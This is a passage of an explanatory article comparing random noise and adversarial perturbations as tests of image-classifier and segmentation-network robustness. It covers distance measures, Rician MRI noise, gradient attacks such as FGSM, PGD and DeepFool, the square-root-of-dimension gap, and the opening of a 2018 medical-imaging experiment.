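# Adversarial perturbations and random noise in tests of neural network robustness

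## Random noise, adversarial perturbations and how each is measured

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns a label, and a segmentation network returns a label for every pixel. In everyday use, images differ slightly from the training data because sensors add noise, compression removes detail and hospitals use different scanners. To measure how much change a trained network tolerates, researchers alter test images and count the wrong answers. Some add random noise, which is drawn from a fixed probability distribution without reference to the model. Others compute an adversarial perturbation, a small change chosen to make that model answer wrongly. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) found that a network for segmenting brain scans can do well on noise and badly on perturbations that are about as hard to see.

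A network that withstands random noise may still fail under the worst small change, because the two tests by definition measure different properties. How well one result predicts the other in practice is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about it.

### Two quantities, one error set

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes both properties in terms of the error set $E$, the set of all inputs that a model gets wrong.

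Noise robustness is the probability that the model answers correctly when a random draw from a stated noise distribution distorts its input. If $q$ is the distribution of noisy images, it equals

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim q}[x \notin E].$$

(Ford and colleagues write "corruption robustness", because $q$ may also stand for blur or other distortions.)

Let $d(x,E)$ be the distance from a clean input $x$ to the nearest point of the error set $E$. The model is adversarially robust at $x$, within a distance $\epsilon$, if $d(x,E) > \epsilon$, which means that it gives the correct answer for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Over a test set, adversarial robustness is the share of inputs for which this holds. Both definitions assume that the change to an input doesn't alter its correct label, so a picture of a frog should still be labeled a frog after noise is added.

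Noise robustness depends on how much of the noise distribution falls inside $E$, and adversarial robustness depends on how close the nearest part of $E$ is. A model can have either kind of robustness without the other. Suppose that the only errors near a photograph lie in a small region at distance 0.1, and that one random draw in a billion lands there. Noise robustness is then almost 1, but the model is not adversarially robust within 0.2. Now suppose that there are no errors within 0.2 but the model is wrong almost everywhere beyond distance 5. The model is then adversarially robust within 0.2, but noise with a typical length of 6 will produce an error on nearly every draw. The only strict implication is that adversarial robustness within $\epsilon$ guarantees a right answer on every noise draw shorter than $\epsilon$. But in images with thousands of pixels, the noise that testers use is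 usually much longer than the adversarial perturbations they worry about, because a random change spreads its length over directions that barely affect the answer.

### Sampling against searching

Noise robustness is a probability, which a tester can easily estimate by running the model on randomly drawn noisy inputs and counting the wrong answers. With 10 wrong answers in 1,000 independent draws, the estimated robustness is 99%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. With no wrong answers in 1,000 draws, the tester can put the true error rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. These calculations don't depend on the number of pixels or on how the network works inside. However, errors much rarer than one in a thousand will probably not appear in a sample of this size.

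The minimum distance from an image to an error, $d(x,E)$, is harder to measure, because the tester would have to rule out errors at every point around the image. Ford and colleagues call computing it exactly infeasible for their networks, so they report the nearest error found by a search, known as an attack. If the attack finds an error at distance 0.15, then $d(x,E)$ is at most 0.15. When an attack finds nothing, there may be no error, or the search may have missed it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) concede in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that one can never be certain that a given attack finds the worst example.

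Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on adversarial robustness and may overestimate it by an unknown amount. An estimate of accuracy under random noise can be too high or too low, but its margin of error can be calculated statistically.

### The size of a change

The terms "small" and "distance" depend on a choice of measure, and the literature uses several. Suppose a change adds $r_i$ to pixel $i$ of an image with $n$ pixels.

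- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |r_i|$.
- The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $r_i^2$, which equals the squared L2 norm divided by $n$.
- SSIM, for structural similarity, is a score of how alike two images look, equal to 1 for identical images.

In an image of 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, adding 0.01 to every pixel gives an L2 norm of 1 and an L-infinity norm (the largest single-pixel change) of 0.01. Turning one black pixel white gives an L2 norm of 1 and an L-infinity norm of 1. The two changes have the same L2 norm and MSE, but their L-infinity norms differ by a factor of 100. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 has an L2 norm very close to 1 and an L-infinity norm of around 0.04.

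SSIM works differently, because it compares patterns. Within a small window it takes the mean brightness of the two images ($m_x$, $m_y$), their variances ($v_x$, $v_y$) and the covariance between them ($c_{xy}$), and computes

$$\frac{2 m_x m_y}{m_x^2 + m_y^2} \cdot \frac{2 c_{xy}}{v_x + v_y},$$

with small constants added above and below each line to avoid division by zero. The score for the image is the average over windows. Now take a window with mean 100 and variance 100. Brightening every pixel by 10 leaves the pattern intact, and the score (without the constants) is 0.995. Raising half the pixels by 10 and lowering the other half by 10, in an arrangement unrelated to the picture, doubles the variance and leaves the covariance where it was, so the score drops to 0.67. L2, L-infinity and MSE are identical for these two changes.

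These measures also disagree on real images. Cetin Tas (2026), in *Wavelet-enhanced autoencoder based image denoising with CNN fusion*, denoised brain MRI scans with three levels of added noise and scored the results by SSIM and by PSNR, a logarithmic version of the MSE on which higher is better. For low, medium and high noise, the PSNR was 22.90, 27.11 and 22.17 decibels, and the SSIM was 0.90, 0.59 and 0.47. PSNR was therefore best at medium noise, and SSIM at low noise. From low to high noise, the MSE implied by those figures rises by less than a fifth, while SSIM falls by almost half. A tester who reports that noise and an attack had "the same size" has therefore matched them on one measure, and they may still differ greatly on others.

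### Rician noise in MRI

Tests on ordinary photographs usually add Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel. MRI needs a different noise model. The scanner records a complex signal, and thermal noise adds a Gaussian error to both the real and imaginary parts at each position in the image. Clinicians mostly look at the magnitude of this complex number, and taking the magnitude is a nonlinear step that changes the noise distribution. *The Rician distribution of noisy MRI data* (Gudbjartsson and Patz, 1995) describes the resulting pixel intensities as Rician, a term named after the engineer Stephen Rice.

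To simulate it for one pixel:

1. Take the true, noise-free intensity $A$ and treat it as the real part of the signal, with an imaginary part of zero.
2. Draw two independent numbers $n_1$ and $n_2$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$.
3. Add $n_1$ to the real part and $n_2$ to the imaginary part.
4. Take the magnitude, $M = \sqrt{(A + n_1)^2 + n_2^2}$.

Suppose $s = 10$ and the draw is $n_1 = -6$, $n_2 = 8$. This draw brightens a background pixel with $A = 0$ to $\sqrt{36 + 64} = 10$ and darkens a tissue pixel with $A = 100$ to $\sqrt{94^2 + 64}$, or about 94.3.

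Noise can only raise the value of the dark background pixel, since a magnitude is never negative. Parker, Schroder and colleagues (2025), in *Rician Likelihood Loss for Quantitative MRI With Self‐Supervised Deep Learning*, give the formula for the mean of $M$, which always exceeds $A$. At $A = 0$ the mean is $s\sqrt{\pi/2}$, so the background pixel averages about 12.5. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, the excess is roughly $s^2/2A$, so the tissue pixel averages about 100.5. The standard deviation is about 6.6 for the background pixel and close to 10 for the tissue pixel.

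Rician noise thus depends on the signal and brightens dark regions. In the example, it shrinks the average gap between tissue and background from 100 to 88, whereas plain Gaussian noise would not shrink it. Rician noise is still random noise in the sense used here, because the draws of $n_1$ and $n_2$ do not depend on the network under test.

According to the review *MRI at low field*, the Rician distribution looks Gaussian when the signal-to-noise ratio $A/s$ is high and departs from that shape below a ratio of about 2. (At exactly 2, with $A = 20$ and $s = 10$, the mean is 22.7.) The ratio in real brain tissue can be well above 2. *Multidimensional MRI Reveals Cellular‐Scale Microstructural Phenotypes in Human Brain Aging* reports median ratios from 8.7 to 27.0 across 28 brain regions in the measurement with the weakest signal. When tissue ratios are this high, the noise is noticeably Rician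 mainly in the background and other dark areas.

*Noise in Magnitude Magnetic Resonance Images* (2008) objects to the phrase "Rician noise", which is still in use, because the pixel values follow the Rician distribution but the underlying noise is Gaussian. A more serious problem for testers is that the formula with a constant $s$ describes only one kind of scanner output. Parker and colleagues restrict it to magnitude images from a single complex image, which is what a single receiver coil or the SENSE method of combining coils typically produces. Modern clinical scanners usually have between 4 and 32 coils, and *Spherical Deconvolution of Multichannel Diffusion MRI Data with Non-Gaussian Noise Models* explains that different ways of combining their signals produce different noise statistics. Aja-Fernández, Vegas-Sánchez-Ferrero and Tristán-Vega call the constant Rician model questionable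 for modern systems for similar reasons. Noise robustness always refers to a stated distribution, so a good score under simulated Rician noise applies to a given scanner only to the extent that the scanner's noise resembles the simulation.

### How attacks search for errors

Most attacks start from a gradient. During training, backpropagation computes how a network's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) changes with each weight. The same procedure can compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and an attacker can use those derivatives to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss.

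**Fast gradient sign method (FGSM).** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, take a single step. With loss $J$, weights $\theta$, image $x$ and correct label $y$, the perturbation is

$$r = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel with a nonzero derivative by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the most damaging change with an L-infinity norm of at most $\epsilon$. It is also the most damaging such change for logistic regression, a linear classifier. One logistic regression model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under this attack at $\epsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values from 0 to 1. For a deep network, the method only approximates the most damaging change,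 and other attacks often do better.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training a network on random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM perturbations with the same per-pixel limit, at least on a simple dataset of handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Networks of the same type had an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM images after training with noise that moved every pixel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, and 90.4% after training with noise that moved each pixel by a random amount between those limits. Training on FGSM perturbations instead reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

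**Projected gradient descent (PGD).** This attack repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size $\alpha$. After each step it moves the image back to the nearest point inside the allowed region whenever the step has gone outside:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\Pi$ is that return to the allowed region. Because the gradient changes from place to place, many small steps can follow a curve that a single large step overshoots.

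Mądry and colleagues studied how much such a search is likely to miss. For several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the allowed distance of each image. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses. They acknowledge that it cannot exclude an isolated error that gradients do not lead to.

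**DeepFool.** FGSM and PGD fix a size and look for the greatest harm. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turn the problem round and look for the smallest L2 change that alters the answer. For a linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, which decides by the sign of $f$, the solution is the straight line to the decision boundary, the surface at which the answer changes:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

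With two pixels, $w = (3, 4)$ and $f(x) = 10$, this gives $r = (-1.2, -1.6)$, of length 2. An FGSM step to the same boundary moves each pixel by 1.43. The FGSM step is slightly longer in L2, at 2.02, but smaller in L-infinity, because DeepFool minimizes the L2 norm here and FGSM minimizes the L-infinity norm. For a neural network, DeepFool replaces the boundary with a flat approximation, steps to it, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. It overshoots by 2% at the end to make sure it crosses the boundary. With many classes, each step goes toward the boundary that appears closest. The procedure is greedy and may miss the true minimum, as its inventors acknowledge.

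A weak search for adversarial perturbations can make the less robust of two networks look more robust. The DeepFool paper compared two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by the average ratio of the perturbation's L2 length to the image's. With FGSM, GoogLeNet appeared more robust than CaffeNet, at 0.047 against 0.035. With DeepFool, the order reversed, at 0.0019 for GoogLeNet and 0.0027 for CaffeNet, and the values were 13 to 25 times smaller. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, since FGSM is not designed for L2 and its step had to be large enough to fool 90% of the images at once. But a tester using only FGSM would still have missed the errors that DeepFool found at shorter distances.

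*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes a saliency-map attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack computes the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel and uses these derivatives to map the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class over the others. It alters the top pixels on the map, recomputes the map and repeats. On handwritten digits, it produced the chosen wrong answer in 97% of attempts while altering an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Such a perturbation can be large in L-infinity even though most of the image is unchanged.

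**Dense Adversary Generation (DAG)** attacks segmentation networks, which label every pixel, so it has to change many labels at once. The attacker supplies a false segmentation and a set of target pixels. In the version Paschali and colleagues use, each step takes the gradient of the false label's score minus the gradient of the correct label's score for each target pixel, sums these differences, and adds the total to the image. Repeated steps push the whole set towards the false labels. One pixel of the scan can influence the labels of many others, so the contributions build on each other.

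### What the attacker knows

All five attacks need gradients, and computing them requires access to the network's architecture and weights. An attack computed with full access to the model under test is a white-box attack. Papernot and colleagues also list attackers with less access, who may have only similar training data, the ability to submit inputs and observe the outputs, or a collection of past inputs and outputs.

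In a transferred attack, or black-box transfer attack, an attacker with similar data trains a substitute network, creates perturbed images that fool it and uses them against the real target. This works because different networks often make the same mistakes on perturbed images, even when their architectures or training data differ. It is usually less effective than a white-box attack. Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transferred attacks; for MNIST the figures were 89% and 95%. A tester who had tried only transferred attacks on the CIFAR-10 network would have overstated its adversarial robustness by at least 18 percentage points.

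An attack with full access to a network can still be weaker than one transferred from another network. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their FGSM-trained digit network directly with FGSM, it misclassified 17.9% of the images. When they used perturbations computed on the original, undefended network, it misclassified 19.6%. The white-box attack therefore missed errors that the transferred perturbations caused on at least 1.7% of the images.

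## How far a random and a worst-case change must go to alter a network's answer

Attacks such as DeepFool alter a network's answer with much smaller changes to an image than random noise requires. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the size of this gap, and several groups have tested how well the same calculation works for neural networks.

### A linear classifier on a scan

Take a scan of 256 by 256 pixels, so the number of pixels is $d = 65{,}536$, with values between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and decides by the sign of the total. Suppose that every weight is +1 or -1, and that this scan has a score of 100. The answer changes when the score falls below 0. (The calculation ignores the limits on pixel values.)

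An attacker who knows the weights can lower every pixel with weight +1 by $e$ and raise every pixel with weight -1 by $e$. Each change lowers the score by $e$, so all $d$ changes lower it by $e \times d$. To lower a score of 100 to 0, the attacker needs $e = 100/65{,}536$, or about 0.0015. That is less than half of one grey level in an image with 256 grey levels.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by $e$, most of the contributions cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation $e\sqrt{d}$, or $256e$. For a typical draw to move the score by 100, $e$ has to be about 0.39, or 100 grey levels. Even then, only about one draw in six changes the answer, because about a third of draws move the score that far and half of those raise it.

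For the same $e$, the two changes have the same L2 norm and the same L-infinity norm. The aligned change moves the score 256 times as far as the random one, because $d/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d} = 256$. For a 512 by 512 pixel scan, the factor would be 512.

In their linear explanation of adversarial perturbations, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason as linear classifiers, since designers build networks from parts that are linear over wide ranges to make them easier to train. The argument also explains why training on noise failed in their digit experiment. The expected product of zero-mean noise with any fixed set of weights is zero, so many noisy training images are no harder for the network than clean ones.

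*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. If the linear explanation held literally, an image and its FGSM version would share a region. In the experiments they lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed more regions than a random direction did. This is good evidence that networks aren't linear between an image and its adversarial version. It is weaker evidence against the factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which only requires the decision boundary to be roughly flat over the relevant distance, and a surface can be roughly flat even if it has many small kinks.

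### The first comparison with noise

Researchers observed the gap between random and worst-case changes before they had the linear explanation for it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest L2 change that would make a network mislabel a handwritten digit. They reported its size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on pixel values from 0 to 1, so the figures can be compared with the standard deviation of Gaussian noise.

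For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 caused an error on every training image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 caused no errors on the same images, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5%. In another example, noise with standard deviation 1, which is as large as the whole range of pixel values, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

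A second experiment compared noise and attacks of nearly equal size on test images of digits. Three small networks had error rates of 2.0% to 2.1% on the clean images. Gaussian noise of size 0.06 raised the error rates to between 2.2% and 2.6%, while attacks averaging about 0.06 raised them to 100%.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. They speculated that these pockets might be scattered densely through input space, like the rational numbers among the reals, but said they did not deeply understand how often such errors occur.

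Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this view. When they gradually increased the size of an FGSM perturbation on an image of a digit, the network gave wrong answers over a continuous range of sizes. They concluded that errors fill broad regions, and that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches. The disagreement is important for tests with noise, because large enough noise will sometimes land in a broad region of errors but may never land in a small pocket.

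### The worst change within a random subspace

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that the gap is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to curved decision boundaries and to changes that are partly random and partly adversarial.

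They let $S$ be a subspace of dimension $m$, a set of directions in which an attacker may change the image. With $k(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to $x$, the smallest successful change within the subspace is

$$r_S^*(x) = \arg\min_{r \in S} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(x + r) \neq k(x).$$

If $S$ contains every direction ($m = d$), the smallest change in $S$ that alters the network's answer is the smallest adversarial perturbation, $r^*(x)$, and its length is the distance to the decision boundary. If $S$ is a single random line ($m = 1$), the length of that change is how far one must go along the line, in either direction, before the answer changes. Fawzi and colleagues call this the random noise regime. In the semi-random regime, $S$ is a random subspace of larger dimension, and the attacker looks for the smallest change inside it that alters the answer.

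The main result is that

$$\|r_S^*(x)\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} \; \|r^*(x)\|_2.$$

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, an attacker confined to $S$ can only use the part of $w$ that lies in $S$. A random $m$-dimensional subspace captures on average a fraction $m/d$ of the squared length of $w$, so the score changes more slowly inside the subspace, by a factor of about $\sqrt{m/d}$. The attacker must therefore go about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as far as an unrestricted one.

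If $m = 0.01d$, the attacker controls about 655 random directions out of the scan's 65,536, and the factor is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. The nearest error in the example above is at an L2 distance of $100/256$, or 0.39, so the attacker now needs a change of length 3.9. Spread evenly over the scan, that is about 4 grey levels per pixel, compared with about 100 for random noise. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions therefore still has most of the advantage over random noise.

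For a single random line, the factor $\sqrt{d}$ gives only an order of magnitude, because some lines run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only far away. With a flat boundary and large $d$, the distance along a random line is between about $0.5\sqrt{d}$ and $16\sqrt{d}$ times the shortest distance in 90% of draws. The scatter shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. In an example that Fawzi and colleagues plot, the bounds are within about 15% of the predicted length once $m$ reaches 250.

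They tested the law on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 random images for each network and a new random subspace for each image. The table gives the measured ratio of the two distances divided by the predicted ratio $\sqrt{d/m}$, with the standard deviation across images. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Network and images | $m/d$ = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
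| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages run from 1.00 to 1.10, which is close to 1 for a law derived from flat boundaries. The spread is widest for MNIST, where a subspace with 1% of the 784 dimensions has only about 8. Both distances come from a search similar to DeepFool, so the agreement is between the shortest changes it found, and shorter ones may exist.

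The table stops at $m/d = 1/100$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is a subspace of about 1,500 dimensions, a long way from the single dimension of purely random noise. For that case Fawzi and colleagues show one picture, a cauliflower that VGG-F mislabels as an artichoke after each of three kinds of change. The random noise is plainly visible, which they attribute to the factor $\sqrt{d}$ of about 400. The worst change within 10 random dimensions is much harder to see. (The 400 is the law's prediction for images of this size, and no average over test images accompanies it.)

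In another demonstration, they built a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. It had about one dimension for every 228 in the image, so the law predicts a factor of about 15. They found a combination of these words that was too faint to see but caused a network to label the image a pineapple. The subspace wasn't truly random, as they acknowledge, but the law still seemed to hold approximately.

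Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the idea with a different attack. They ran PGD on 10,000 ImageNet images against a ResNet50, letting it change only a random $m$ of each image's $d$ pixel values, and recorded how often it succeeded at each perturbation size. With an L2 limit, multiplying the perturbation size by $\sqrt{m/d}$ made the success curves for different $m$ coincide, as Fawzi and colleagues would predict. With an L-infinity limit, the factor that made them coincide was $m/d$.

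Both rules follow from the linear model. Suppose the attacker of the scan may change only 655 randomly chosen pixels. Each of them must then change 100 times as much, by 0.15 instead of 0.0015, which raises the L-infinity norm by a factor of 100. The L2 norm rises only by a factor of 10, from 0.39 to 3.9, because 100 times fewer pixels change. Godfrey and colleagues found that success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

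### How flat the boundary must be

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues needed a condition on curvature. For each point on the boundary, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, on whichever side has less room. They define the curvature $\kappa$ as 1 divided by the smallest radius of these balls. A flat boundary has $\kappa = 0$ because balls of any size fit.

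For two classes, the law holds up to constant factors if

$$\kappa \, \|r^*(x)\|_2 \leq \frac{0.2}{\zeta} \cdot \frac{m}{d},$$

where $\zeta$ is close to 1 for large $m$ and much larger for small $m$. The right-hand side shrinks with $m$, so the condition is hardest to meet when $m = 1$, which is the case of purely random noise.

A random change is sensitive to curvature that hardly affects a semi-random one, because it travels farther before reaching the boundary. If $r$ is the shortest distance to the boundary, a random change has to travel about $\sqrt{d}\,r$, nearly parallel to the boundary. Over a distance $t$, a boundary with radius of curvature $R$ bends away from its tangent plane by about $t^2/2R$, which is $dr^2/2R$ when $t = \sqrt{d}\,r$. This bend equals $r$ when $R = dr/2$, which for the scan is $32{,}768r$. A semi-random change with $m = 0.01d$ travels only $10r$, and the same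 amount of bending over that distance requires a radius of just $50r$.

The proven condition is stricter still. To guarantee the law with at least 80% probability on the scan, the radius must be at least about 580 times the distance to the boundary when $m = 0.01d$, and about 360 million times when $m = 1$. Much of the 360 million figure comes from conservative constants, so the law may hold on boundaries that fail the condition.

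Because $\kappa$ is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary instead of measuring it directly. The boundary looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes meet. Using the curvature of some of these slices, they found the condition satisfied at $m = 0.001d$, though they acknowledged that a slice does not give the $\kappa$ in the theorem. For purely random noise, the theorem therefore depends on an assumption they did not check.

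### Noise that causes a chosen error rate

A tester who adds noise usually wants to know how often the network fails, rather than how far one random line goes before the answer changes. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, define the size of noise accordingly. They fix an error rate $\tau$ and a noise distribution, and find the smallest scale $\alpha$ at which

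$$\mathbb{P}\left[k(x + \alpha v) \neq k(x)\right] \geq \tau,$$

where $v$ is a random draw from the distribution. They then compare $\alpha$ with the distance to the decision boundary.

For a linear classifier and independent Gaussian noise, the ratio is again proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, with a constant that depends on $\tau$. On the scan, noise that changes the answer in 1.5% of draws has a standard deviation of 0.18 per pixel and a length of about 46, which is 118 times the distance to the boundary. The ratio is 247 for an error rate of 15% and still about 54 for one error in a million. When the boundary is flat, the error rate and the noise level together determine the distance to it. Ford and colleagues turned this relation into a formula for predicting attacks.

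If the noise moves each pixel by a random amount up to a limit, and the attacker faces the same kind of limit, the ratio of the random change to the worst-case change depends on how the classifier spreads its weight over the pixels. The ratio is of order $\sqrt{d}$ when the weights point in a random direction. A classifier that uses only one pixel gives the attacker no such advantage, because changing the other pixels has no effect.

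Franceschi and colleagues extended these results to networks whose boundary near the image fits between two parallel planes. Their estimate of noise tolerance has one adjustable constant, which they set using a linear digit classifier at an error rate of 1.5%. With the same constant, the estimate closely matched VGG-19's tolerance to several kinds of uniform noise on 200 ImageNet images. This is better evidence about random noise than the table of semi-random results, since the noise is fully random and the constant came from a different classifier, although the distances to the boundary still came from DeepFool.

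In a further test, they added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, with more noise on brighter ones. The theory predicted a ratio between $0.5\sqrt{d}$ and $2\sqrt{d}$ at an error rate of 15%. Over 30,000 images the ratio mostly stayed in this range, but it exceeded the upper limit for some images with many white pixels, where VGG-19 tolerated the noise better than expected. They suspect this is because white pixels often belong to the background, where changes affect the classifier less. Rician noise also depends on image brightness, although in a different way, so a tester shouldn't assume that the usual constants apply to it.

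Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how rarely noise crosses a flat boundary when it is shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance. If the boundary is at distance $r$ and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius $b$ around the image, the probability of an error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{b^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

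For the scan, noise 10 times as long as the distance to the boundary has less than one chance in $10^{143}$ of changing the answer. The upper bound on that chance rises to about 1.9% at 100 times the distance and about 30% at 256 times. Noise therefore goes from harmless to harmful over a fairly narrow range of sizes.

In tests on real networks, each image was attacked and then given 2,000 random changes with lengths up to 10 times that of the smallest successful attack. On ImageNet, attacks succeeded on 94.2% of images for a ResNet50 and 97.1% for VGG-19. Among those images, any of the 2,000 random changes caused an error on only 2.5% for the ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG-19.

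On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values each, the networks separated two classes at a time. In the median problem, attacks succeeded on 90% of test images, and at least one of the 2,000 draws of random noise caused an error on 40.6% of the images where the attack succeeded. By the formula, a flat boundary at the distance the attack found would allow errors on at most about one image in 5,000. Either the attack often overestimated the distance to the boundary, or the boundary is not flat over the range the noise covers. The gap between noise and attacks in real networks is large, but its size is therefore less certain than the formula implies.

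Sutton and colleagues note that the gap between the random and worst-case distances can also disappear. If typical images lie closer to the decision boundary as the number of dimensions grows, random noise of a fixed length keeps causing errors at a steady rate. Such a classifier would be of little use, because ordinary small variations would often change its answers.

### A small ball of errors near the scan

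All of these results assume something about the shape of the decision boundary. Without such an assumption, the nearest error can be arbitrarily close to the input, however accurate the network is under noise, as the following classifier shows.

Take the same scan $x$ and choose a point $c$ at a distance of 0.15 from it. Suppose that the classifier's score for any input $z$ is

$$f(z) = \|z - c\|_2 - 0.05,$$

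and that its answer is right when the score is positive. All its errors then lie in a ball of radius 0.05 around $c$, and the nearest one is 0.1 away from the scan.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 in every pixel has a length of about 25.6, but only noise shorter than 0.2 can land in the ball. The probability of landing there is below one in $10^{100{,}000}$, so no feasible number of draws will reveal an error. Weaker noise doesn't help. Even if every draw had a length of exactly 0.15, fewer than one direction in $10^{31{,}000}$ would lead into the ball. If the errors instead filled everything beyond a flat boundary at the same distance of 0.1, the original noise would cause an error in about 16% of draws.

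DeepFool enters the ball in one step. The gradient of $f$ at the scan has length 1 and points directly away from $c$, so the method moves 0.1 toward $c$ and reaches the boundary. Its usual 2% overshoot then takes it inside.

This classifier violates the curvature condition. The ball has a radius of 0.05, so $\kappa$ is 20, and $\kappa$ times the distance to the boundary is 2, while the condition allows at most 0.2, even when $m = d$. The semi-random law also fails here. A random subspace with 1% of the dimensions passes the ball's center $c$ at a distance of about 0.149, so it misses the ball, and no perturbation in the subspace, however large, changes the classifier's answer. The subspace would need about 89% of all dimensions to reach the ball.

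The same construction works for any noise distribution with a density, such as Gaussian noise, and for any distance, however small. One can place the centre of the ball within that distance and shrink the ball until the noise lands in it as rarely as one likes.

Only experiments can show whether trained networks contain such balls. The close agreement in the semi-random experiments suggests that the errors DeepFool finds usually lie beyond broad, fairly flat boundaries, which fits the account of Goodfellow and colleagues better than the pockets Szegedy and colleagues described. But those experiments cover only errors that a gradient search can reach. If the score in the example were constant everywhere except very close to the ball, the gradient at the scan would be zero, and DeepFool would miss the ball just as noise does. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD has the same limitation.

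Turning accuracy under noise into a guaranteed minimum distance to a different answer requires changing the classifier. Randomised smoothing does this by replacing the network's answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. A region of misclassified inputs that the noise almost never hits cannot change that vote.

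## Brain MRI with Rician noise and skin images with Gaussian noise: the 2018 experiment

Most of the comparisons so far used digits or everyday photographs, with attacks that had full access to the network's weights. In 2018, Paschali and colleagues compared noise and attacks on medical images, using attacks transferred from other networks. They wanted a test to distinguish networks that score equally on clean images, and argued that attacks do this better than noise. Their results show that a network can tolerate noise and still fail under attack, but give weaker support to the claim that attacks are the better test.

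### Networks, images and attacks

The classification experiment used the Dermofit library, a set of 1,300 close-up photographs of skin lesions in ten classes, with diagnoses confirmed by tissue examination. Half of the images were used for training and half for testing, with no patient in both halves. The three networks were InceptionV3 and InceptionV4, which have more than 100 layers each, and the much more compact MobileNet. All three started from weights trained on ImageNet.

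The segmentation experiment used 27 brain MRI volumes from OASIS, a public collection, and labeled structures across the whole brain. An 80-20 split by patient leaves only five or six volumes for testing. The three networks had similar complexity but differed in their skip connections, which pass the output of an early layer directly to a later one. SegNet has none, UNet has long-range ones, and DenseNet has both long-range and short-range ones.

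The classifiers faced FGSM, DeepFool and the saliency-map attack. The segmentation networks faced Dense Adversary Generation, which pushes the output towards a false segmentation. Paschali and colleagues used three kinds of false segmentation:

- Type A labels the whole image as background.
- Type B gives a small percentage of pixels a randomly chosen wrong label.
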